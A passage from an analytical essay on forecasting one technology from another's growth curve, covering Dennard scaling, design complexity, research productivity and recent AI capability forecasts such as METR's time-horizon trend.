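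The eight forecasts that didn't borrow another technology's curve did no better on growth rate, and only one clearly passed. This small group therefore gives no evidence that borrowing a curve is worse than extending a technology's own. But the group is unusual because it includes two government targets, an industry plan and an official scenario that its publisher says isn't a forecast. The first test is also hard to pass, as the solar example showed. The sizes of the errors are more informative than the pass rates. Trend forecasts in the study by Nagy and colleagues were typically wrong by a factor of 2.8 after 20 years, while Gore's analogy was wrong by a factor of about 12 after ten.

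### Why the count is only a rough guide

Selective memory distorts the count in both directions. Successful forecasts, like the Air Force's speed curve, get retold, and forecasters advertise their own successes, as Kurzweil did with his 86% figure.

Spectacular failures get retold too. A forecast of near-infinite speed by 1982 makes a better story than one that was 20% out, and critics of Moore's-law thinking collect the worst examples. Some correct forecasts are forgotten because the result soon looks obvious. Smil lists digital cameras among the products that better chips improved. Plenty of people in the 1990s probably expected cameras to improve about as fast as chips, but those forecasts rarely get written about. Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger, so there is no way to correct for them.

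The cases are also not independent. Kurzweil and Moravec made five of the 22 borrowed forecasts, and many of the others were based on the same technology, computer chips. If five same-rate analogies produce no clear success, the true success rate could still be well above zero. Even if 30% of such forecasts came true, all five would miss about one time in six.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Kurzweil's forecast for medicine is partly an inference from cheap sequencing, so it could go in the input-to-outcome row, and the two hydrogen forecasts may not have relied on solar's learning rate at all. Several verdicts, including those on green hydrogen and air capture, are provisional. Moving two or three cases would noticeably change the smaller rows. For a new same-rate analogy with chips, the patent study's base rate of one in ten is probably a better starting point than the table's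 zero out of five.

A fair count would need a list of forecasts based on another technology's growth, compiled before the outcomes were known, with a unit, a rate and a date for each. Kahn and Wiener compiled their list in advance, so it is still useful after nearly 60 years, but most of its entries gave no rate and no date more exact than the end of the century.

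## Why has computing improved faster than most technologies?

Computing improved faster than most technologies mainly because engineers could keep making transistors smaller for decades, and a smaller transistor was better in almost every way. Few other products improve when they shrink. Chips also started far from physical limits, and customers bought enough of them to fund increasingly expensive research.

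### What happens when a transistor shrinks

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through the silicon underneath, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking a transistor so that it still works well. They divided the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same number, and increased the concentration of added impurities in the silicon to match. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same, so electrons move at the same speed over a shorter distance.

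The group tested the rules by building transistors in two sizes, one five times smaller than the other. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five for the smaller one, the two sets of measurements nearly matched.

Chipmakers usually shrink transistor dimensions by about 30% per generation, or a factor of 1.4. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) describes the effects of one such step. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, so the energy falls by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7.

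| Quantity | Divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and voltage | 1.4 | 71% of the old value |
| Area of a transistor | 1.4² | 51%, so twice as many fit |
| Time to switch | 1.4 | 71%, so it can switch 40% more often |
| Energy per switch | 1.4³ | 36% |
| Power per transistor | 1.4² | 51% |
| Power per square millimetre of chip | 1 | No change |

The same area of silicon therefore does about 2.7 times as much switching, produces no more heat, and costs roughly the same to make. After ten such steps, each switch takes about 1/24,000 as much energy.

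Improvements in precision also had a large effect because components cover an area, so the number that fit on a chip grows with the square of the precision. Brooks calculates that 25 doublings, which put 33.5 million times as many components on a chip, require equipment only about 5,800 times more precise.

According to The Technium, Moore used to joke that if air travel had improved like Intel's chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but it would be the size of a shoebox. Chips could shrink because a calculation doesn't have to be any particular size, while an airliner has to be big enough to hold its passengers.

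### Why the rules failed around 2005

Dennard and colleagues had already identified the weak point of transistor scaling in 1974. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and the leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Temperature determines how steep that relationship is, and a chip's temperature doesn't fall when its parts shrink. In a typical transistor, lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage roughly tenfold. Cutting a threshold of 0.4 volts by 30% would therefore raise the leakage more than tenfold, and the next cut would multiply it again.

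Leakage didn't matter much while it was a tiny share of a chip's power. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues cite a calculation by Nose and Sakurai that a chip is most efficient for its speed when leakage is about 30% of the power it uses for switching. Designers who had reached that point had no reason to lower the threshold voltage further, and lowering the supply voltage alone slowed the chip down. Supply voltages had fallen in step with dimensions since the mid-1990s, but they hardly fell at all from the "130 nm" generation of chips, in about 2001.

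Insulators also reached a limit. They leaked significantly when they were less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

With the voltage fixed, energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4, so twice as many transistors switching 40% more often produce twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even if designers don't raise the switching speed, the heat rises by 40%.

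Chips had become hot. Horowitz and colleagues found that their power per unit area had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, partly because designers doubled clock speeds each generation instead of raising them by 40%. Clock speeds levelled off between about 2004 and 2007, depending on the source. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to put several processors on one chip. According to Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law*, computer performance grew by more than 50% a year from 1985 to 2004 and more slowly afterwards.

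### How far each technology was from its limit

Brooks explains the long run of improvement by comparing a bit to a pile of sand. If all that matters is whether there is a pile on the table, half as much sand works just as well, and so does half of that. A circuit only needs to distinguish a yes from a no, so engineers could keep using less material until they were limited by the size of atoms and the leakage of electrons.

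Moore pointed out the exception in 1965, when he wrote that the greatest fundamental limit on one class of circuits was the lack of large capacitors and inductors, because these parts need a large volume to store energy. Batteries have the same problem, and engines and aircraft also have to deliver energy, not just a signal.

At first, hardly anyone knew how small silicon transistors could get. Moore asked Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, how far a transistor could shrink before electrons leaked through its insulating layers. Mead told Courtland in *Q&A*, an IEEE Spectrum interview, that he and his student Bruce Hoeneisen calculated a limit of about 150 nanometres, roughly a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought possible. Gates on leading chips are now about a tenth of that length, because engineers later changed the transistor's materials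 and shape.

The distance to a limit is easiest to compare in doublings:

| Measure | Level reached | Physical limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of silicon solar panels | About 23% | About 29% | 0.3 |
| Efficiency of the best gas-fired power stations | About 64% | Below 100% | Less than 0.7 |
| Energy density of the first lithium-ion cells | About 100 Wh/kg | About 580 Wh/kg | 2.5 |
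| Energy efficiency of today's chips | At most a thousandth of the limit | The Landauer limit | At least 10 |

The Landauer limit is the least energy physics allows for erasing one bit at a given temperature. Soft Machines says today's chips use several orders of magnitude more than this, so the table uses a cautious factor of 1,000.

Aircraft speed has no single limit of this kind, but air resistance rises steeply as aircraft fly faster. At a given height, doubling the speed roughly quadruples the resistance, and crossing the speed of sound adds more.

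A distant limit shows only that improvement is possible. Silicon transistors are still far from the Landauer limit, but nobody knows how to get them close to it, and their density is growing much more slowly than it did in the 1990s.

Limits on performance are also a poor guide to cost. Solar panels became about 280 times cheaper per watt while their efficiency roughly doubled. Explaining how fast a product gets cheaper requires a theory of how people improve designs.

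### The more parts depend on one another, the slower the progress

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a design as a set of parts, or steps in a process, each with its own cost. One step might be moving a box across a room, which a factory could do with a forklift or a conveyor belt. The model improves the design by trial and error:

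1. Pick one part at random.
2. Find every part that a change to it would affect. Counting the part itself, there are d of them.
3. Give all d parts new costs at random.
4. Keep the change only if the d parts together now cost less than before.

Suppose first that each part is independent, so d = 1, and that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a part costs 0.1, a random replacement has a one-in-ten chance of being cheaper, and a successful replacement halves the cost on average. As the part gets cheaper, improvements become both rarer and smaller in absolute terms, and the cost c changes with each attempt by about:

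change in c ≈ −c × c/2

The cost then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. When a change affects several parts, their new costs have to be low together, which is much less likely. In general:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part, and it equals 1 in the simple case above. The formula implies that halving the cost takes γd doublings in the number of attempts.

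| γd | Attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 5 | 32 times | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 7% |

If the number of attempts grows in proportion to total production, this is Wright's law, and the last column is the learning rate. Forecasters often assume a learning rate of 20%, which corresponds to a γd of about three.

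The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a product with a billion parts can improve as quickly as one with ten if each change affects the same small number of parts. In real designs, some parts have more connections than others, and the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. The model then produces long periods with little progress and occasional large drops in cost.

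In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), Basnet and Magee tested the prediction that a technology's rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the complexity of its design. According to an earlier version of the study, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), they used the text of patents covering four decades to estimate how much the parts of each technology interact. Technologies with more interactions improved more slowly.

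Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the technologies improving faster than chips depend on software, and they offer a related explanation. Programmers divide software into modules that interact as little as possible, so they can change one without breaking the others. Malhotra and Schmidt's grid for energy technologies follows the same logic, with solar panels in the simple corner and nuclear plants among the complex ones.

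The model simplifies by assuming that inventors try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and nobody can measure γ directly. It also doesn't obviously explain chips. A chip contains billions of nearly identical transistors, but the manufacturing steps depend heavily on one another. For example, a machine that projects finer lines is of little use until chemists have a coating that can record them. According to the model, this dependence should have slowed the industry, unless companies found a way to change many steps together.

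### Did Moore's law make itself come true?

In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, began publishing a roadmap that set out what the industry's suppliers had to achieve and by when. Optics, coatings and materials companies could start work years ahead, knowing that the others were aiming for the same date. Brooks notes that computer makers could also design a machine a couple of years before its launch, because they knew how much memory a chip would hold by then.

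Mead and Moore thought Moore's law was largely self-fulfilling. Mead said it was "about human belief" rather than physics, because people put in the effort only if they expect it to succeed. Moore wrote in 1996 that any company that fell off the curve would fall behind, so the curve "sort of drives itself". IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* likewise argues that nothing about the law was inevitable.

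The best evidence for this view is that companies have changed the rate on purpose. According to The Technium, IBM improved the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991, a pace that kept its profits high. Smaller rivals began improving faster, so IBM raised its target to 60% a year, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. Moore said chipmakers also moved from a new generation every three years to one every two, to get ahead of competitors.

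Kevin Kelly, who wrote the Technium essay, replied that if belief drove progress in computing, it should do the same for other technologies. Investors and customers would have welcomed a two-year doubling in batteries or solar panels, but neither technology achieved one. He also pointed out that some curves began long before anyone noticed them. Hard disks were improving exponentially by 1956, nine years before Moore's article.

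Solar prices were falling exponentially, though more slowly than chip prices, so Kelly was wrong to say they weren't. But his main point holds up well. Battery energy density kept growing by about 5% a year even when the US government set an ambitious target and paid for a research centre to pursue it. Chipmakers have also missed their own targets, including the gate length in their 2001 roadmap.

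The two sides agree more than they seem to. When Courtland suggested to Mead that physics also had to allow the progress, Mead agreed that this was why he had needed to work out where the limit was. Kelly accepted that money and regulation can change the curve's slope. A shared target probably explains much of the chip curve's regularity, but it can speed up progress only where physics allows it, so a forecaster who wants "a Moore's law" for another technology needs more than an industry roadmap.

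### A steady curve took ever more researchers

The regularity of the chip curve hides how much harder the work became. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so the figure includes equipment as well as people. The growth rate of chip density hardly changed over the period studied, so the productivity of each researcher must have fallen about 18-fold, or roughly 7% a year.

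Soft Machines cites an estimate by the same economists that research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, which would put most of the increase after 1995.

If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level and research productivity had still fallen 18-fold, transistor density would be growing by about 2% a year instead of 35% or more. This estimate probably exaggerates the effect, because fewer researchers would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. Either way, density doubled every two years in an industry that kept multiplying its research budget.

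Chipmakers could afford this because their annual sales grew from a few billion dollars in the mid-1970s to more than $600 billion in 2024. Even so, the expense led most companies to stop making the most advanced chips. By the late 2010s, the most advanced factories cost more than $10 billion each, and Soft Machines counted only four companies that could still make such chips. One of them, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing more advanced chips in 2018.

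Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in every industry they examined. A technology with a flat research budget should therefore improve more slowly over time, even if its physics is as favourable as silicon's.

### Four questions to ask before borrowing a curve

These explanations suggest four questions for anyone who wants to use one technology's growth to forecast another's:

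1. *Shared cause.* Does whatever made the source improve also operate in the target?
2. *Distant limit.* How many doublings can the target make before it reaches a physical limit?
3. *A measure buyers want.* Will customers pay for more of the quantity on the chart?
4. *Funding that can grow.* Can the budget keep rising as improvements get harder to find?

The table applies them to five earlier cases. For airliners the source is military aircraft, and for the others it is computer chips.

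| Target | Shared cause? | Distant limit? | Do buyers want it? | Can funding grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed after 1958 | Yes: the same engines and wings | No: drag rises steeply | No: airlines wanted cheap seats | No: only governments paid |
| Battery energy density | No | No: two or three doublings | Yes | Yes |
| Tokamak performance | No | Far enough for a power plant | Not until a plant works | No: the American budget shrank |
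| Writing DNA | Partly: many reactions at once | Yes | Only a little: one correct gene is enough | No: a small market |
| Reading DNA | Partly: many reactions at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reading DNA has the best answers to the questions and is the only one of the five that improved faster than its source technology. This only weakly supports the questions, because they come partly from the same cases. A forecaster in 2000 would also have struggled to answer some of the questions, since hardly anyone knew then that laboratories would soon read millions of DNA fragments at once.

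If the two technologies don't share a cause of growth, the source's growth rate is no evidence about the target's, and the target's own record is a better starting point for a forecast. Even the target's own trend is likely to flatten if the technology is close to its limit, buyers don't want more, or the budget can't grow.

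## What does this record imply for AI forecasts today?

The record of forecasting one technology from another's growth matters most for forecasts that use AI's progress to predict something else, such as cures or economic growth. It applies only weakly to forecasts that extend AI's own measured progress, as Moore did for chips in 1965. In 2025 and 2026, forecasts of that kind mostly turned out too low.

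Today's AI forecasters use one trend to predict another in three main ways. They infer AI's abilities from computing power, apply its progress on software tasks to other kinds of work, and infer its effects on medicine, energy or the economy from what it can do.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI's own progress is the time horizon, which METR uses to compare AI systems with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

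1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on a computer, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task took people.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

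The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). These figures imply that b is about 0.8. The formula gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

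A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster. The two hours are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

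### From one hour to 27 in twenty months

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extended the trend and predicted that in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

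METR announced the result on social media as a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents". The post spread widely, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to it in *The latest AI scaling graph*. METR borrowed only the name from Moore's law, as Ramez Naam did for solar panels. It took the growth rate from AI's own record, and that rate was more than three times as fast as Moore's law.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at up to 27 hours. The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and shows the horizon twenty months later for different doubling times.

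| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.8 hours |
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours, the reported figure |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | 47 hours |

A forecaster who took the Moore's law label literally would have been too low by a factor of 15. METR's own trend was also too low, by a factor of about four.

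The 27 hours come from a different and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough. METR's older set had run out of hard tasks, and from May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the set it adopted in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the other times. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

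Such errors affect the level much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. That would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours is well above the seven that the original trend implied.

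The statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, so the scale makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was. The growth since March 2025 began above 30 minutes, where Fithian found a much steadier relationship between human time and difficulty for AI.

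The doubling time also depends on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from 27 hours, two years of growth to November 2028 would give about 290 hours (seven working weeks) with a seven-month doubling time, or about 2,700 hours (well over a working year) with a 3.6-month one. The faster rate has only two or three years of data behind it, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast much further ahead than that depends mainly on whether the forecaster has the right trend.

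### How recent AI forecasts did

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

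| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, March 2025 | About 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | About 75% |
| Todd, on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
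| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |

Some forecasts were too fast. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. The early predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, were also too fast. But in November 2026, Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

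Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of training costs had put transformative AI around 2050, now works at METR. In January 2026 the record time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. About five weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. So far the January forecast looks better than the revision, which was a reaction to a single estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. But the new tasks are harder than the old ones, and the figure might have been higher on the old set.

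OpenAI's success is the hardest to judge because the company both defined the target and measured the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both statements can be true, because a researcher who directs an agent can correct it along the way.

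### The case that AI's curve will bend

Every exponential ends, and many of the curves in this history flattened soon after people began to rely on them. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's curve was already flattening. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that growth had passed its midpoint. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a forecast of their own.

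METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because an S-curve fitted only to its early part can give very different limits after small changes in the data. Forecasts of when the curve will bend can still be tested. A logistic curve reaches its midpoint at half its limit, so a forecaster who put the midpoint of a curve in hours at the five-hour record of January 2026 was predicting a limit of about ten hours. Public models have passed that limit, which refutes an early bend but doesn't rule out one at 100 or 1,000 hours.

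Some S-curves in AI are also caused by the test. A score out of 100% has to flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the models keep improving. METR's time horizon avoids this only as long as METR can find harder tasks.

The recent acceleration may have had a one-time cause. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability at about the time of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, companies were then also using more computation for running models and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning had started as a small part of the training budget, so companies could increase it very quickly for a while. Some forecasters therefore expected the trend to return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November 2026.

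METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) is further evidence against a slowdown. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Using figures OpenAI published for predictions of its own code, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computation, would have suggested a slowdown. The data cover one company and one type of text, and a forecaster still has to estimate what a model with a lower loss can do.

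Money is the most predictable limit on this growth. By Epoch AI's figures, spending and longer training runs account for about 2.4-fold growth in computation each year. If the cost of a training run grew at that rate from $100 million in 2023, it would reach about $46 billion in 2030 and more than $600 billion in 2033. No company can sustain that for long unless AI earns enormous sums. Electricity and chip production also take years to expand, though Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that both could support training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030.

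If spending stopped growing tomorrow, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective computation by about 4.5 a year, compared with 10.7 now. On a logarithmic scale, that is 63% of the present pace. If time horizons follow effective computation, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5.7. The slowdown would probably be larger than this, because researchers need big experiments to find better algorithms, but AI would still improve faster than chips.

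A related worry is that agents do longer tasks only because companies spend more on running them. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the hourly cost of some agents is approaching that of a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. One way to settle the question is to check whether the cost of running agents on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. If it does, agents will eventually cost more than the people they replace.

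AI could also delay a slowdown in its progress by doing the research itself. Chip density kept its pace only because the industry multiplied its number of researchers, and AI companies may be able to add researchers by running more copies of a model. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well because, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

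Cotra argues that long horizons might arrive sooner than a trend suggests because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. A team can split a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks each, but can't usefully split an hour of debugging. If the pieces were fully separable, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because planning the division well might take a person two months.

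### Does progress in software carry over to other work?

Progress in software carries over to other tasks whose answers a computer can check, but much less reliably to work that needs judgement. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's software tasks are tidier than most software jobs because the instructions are complete and a program can mark the answers. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and when Transformer's *Against the METR graph* appeared, no model had scored above 30% on the messiest half. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 experiment in which software project maintainers reviewed code written by agents and found about half of the code that passed the automatic tests not good enough to accept.

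The November report added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored, finding none good enough to use. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton-trained computer scientist and prominent sceptic, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from a year earlier, when it rated every model clearly below.

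In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) made the strongest numerical case against extending the software trend. He compared estimates derived from METR's measurements with data on the work that OpenAI's and Google's employees give to agents. Faisal reports that the real horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and the figures Naam took from *AI 2027* were more than 100 times longer. Naam found that the gap was widening.

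The size of this gap depends partly on the choice of an 80% success threshold. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably just under three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Some requests may also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of them were, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length. Employees also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which makes progress look slower than it is.

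None of this explains away Naam's main point, that the trend in real work may have a different slope. If the real horizon is nine times shorter but doubles just as fast, real work lags METR's tasks by about 11 months, and a lead-lag forecast would work well. If the gap keeps widening, nobody can use the software trend to forecast dates for anything else. Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October 2026, too short a period to show which is happening.

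Agents' performance varies by type of task, even within one company. At OpenAI, they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. Although both are technical work, neither figure could be deduced from the other.

Reinforcement learning may explain these differences. Newsroom America notes that it has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer, and is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An agent can attempt a programming problem thousands of times in an hour. A robot can practise only as fast as real objects move, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them, and an experiment with living cells may take days. Epoch AI's fourth measure of AI ability, the one that didn't accelerate, allows models only five attempts and no outside tools.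 Epoch AI suggests the reason is that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on working under such restrictions.

Office work falls in between. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals from 44 occupations compare an AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The share of tasks on which the AI did at least as well rose from 39% for GPT-5 in mid-2025 to 71% for GPT-5.2 that December, which suggests the gains weren't confined to code. But the test gives models complete instructions for self-contained tasks, so it leaves out much of what makes a job difficult, such as working out what a client wants.

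### Will AI's abilities bring cures and faster growth?

Like the forecasts based on cheap genome sequencing, forecasts of AI's effects on medicine could be wrong because something other than the technology limits progress. The best-known is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who predicted that powerful AI could compress 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years.

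Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster and nothing else changes, the total falls from ten years to 6.4, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make the process only about 1.7 times as fast. To speed up the whole process tenfold, AI would have to shorten testing and approval too.

Amodei knows this and discusses slow experiments and clinical trials at length. One reply is that AI could raise the number of successful drugs without speeding up the development of each one. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so a model that could identify those drugs in advance would yield up to ten times as many from the same number of trials. That would require what Scannell calls predictive validity, which drug companies have struggled with for decades. The Covid-19 vaccines showed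 that testing can go much faster when governments pay for it and many people are catching the disease.

Construction is a similar bottleneck in energy. Governments settled on the ITER fusion reactor's present size in 2001, so an AI that designed a better tokamak in a week would have saved little of the time since then.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main sceptical argument about AI's effect on the economy. They separate inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy, which can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Their standard example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and work around many small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect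 AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

Faster progress on METR's tasks doesn't refute this, because they weren't forecasting how long a task AI could do. The relevant test is economic growth, which has not yet sped up. Their view applies least to AI research, because AI companies can use their own tools without waiting for customers to adopt them. OpenAI says its researchers use agents throughout the day, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

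### Three borrowed forecasts

For one current forecast of each kind, the table answers the four questions from the comparison of chips with other technologies. The first forecast comes from the 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which puts human-level AI at about 2030 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates. The second is OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI hasn't said it derived the date from the software trend, so that row tests what the trend would imply.

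| Forecast | Shared cause? | Distant limit? | Do buyers want it? | Can funding grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to ability: human-level AI in about 2030 | Yes, but cheaper chips supply only about a sixth of the growth | Power and chips seem sufficient until about 2030 | Yes | Yes, for a few more years |
| Software to research: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Partly: the same models, but research is harder to check | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
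| Ability to medicine: 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 | Partly: AI speeds up discovery more than trials | Far away for most diseases | Yes | Partly: trials are expensive |

Only one of the four past inferences from an input that could be judged on growth rate got the rate right, which suggests that the rate assumed in forecasts of human-level AI in 2030 will probably be wrong too. But an error in the rate matters less over four years than it did over Cotra's thirty. If progress is 25% slower or faster than assumed, the date moves by only about a year. The larger uncertainty is how much computation human-level AI needs. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in that requirement shifts the date by about three years, or closer to five if spending stops growing.

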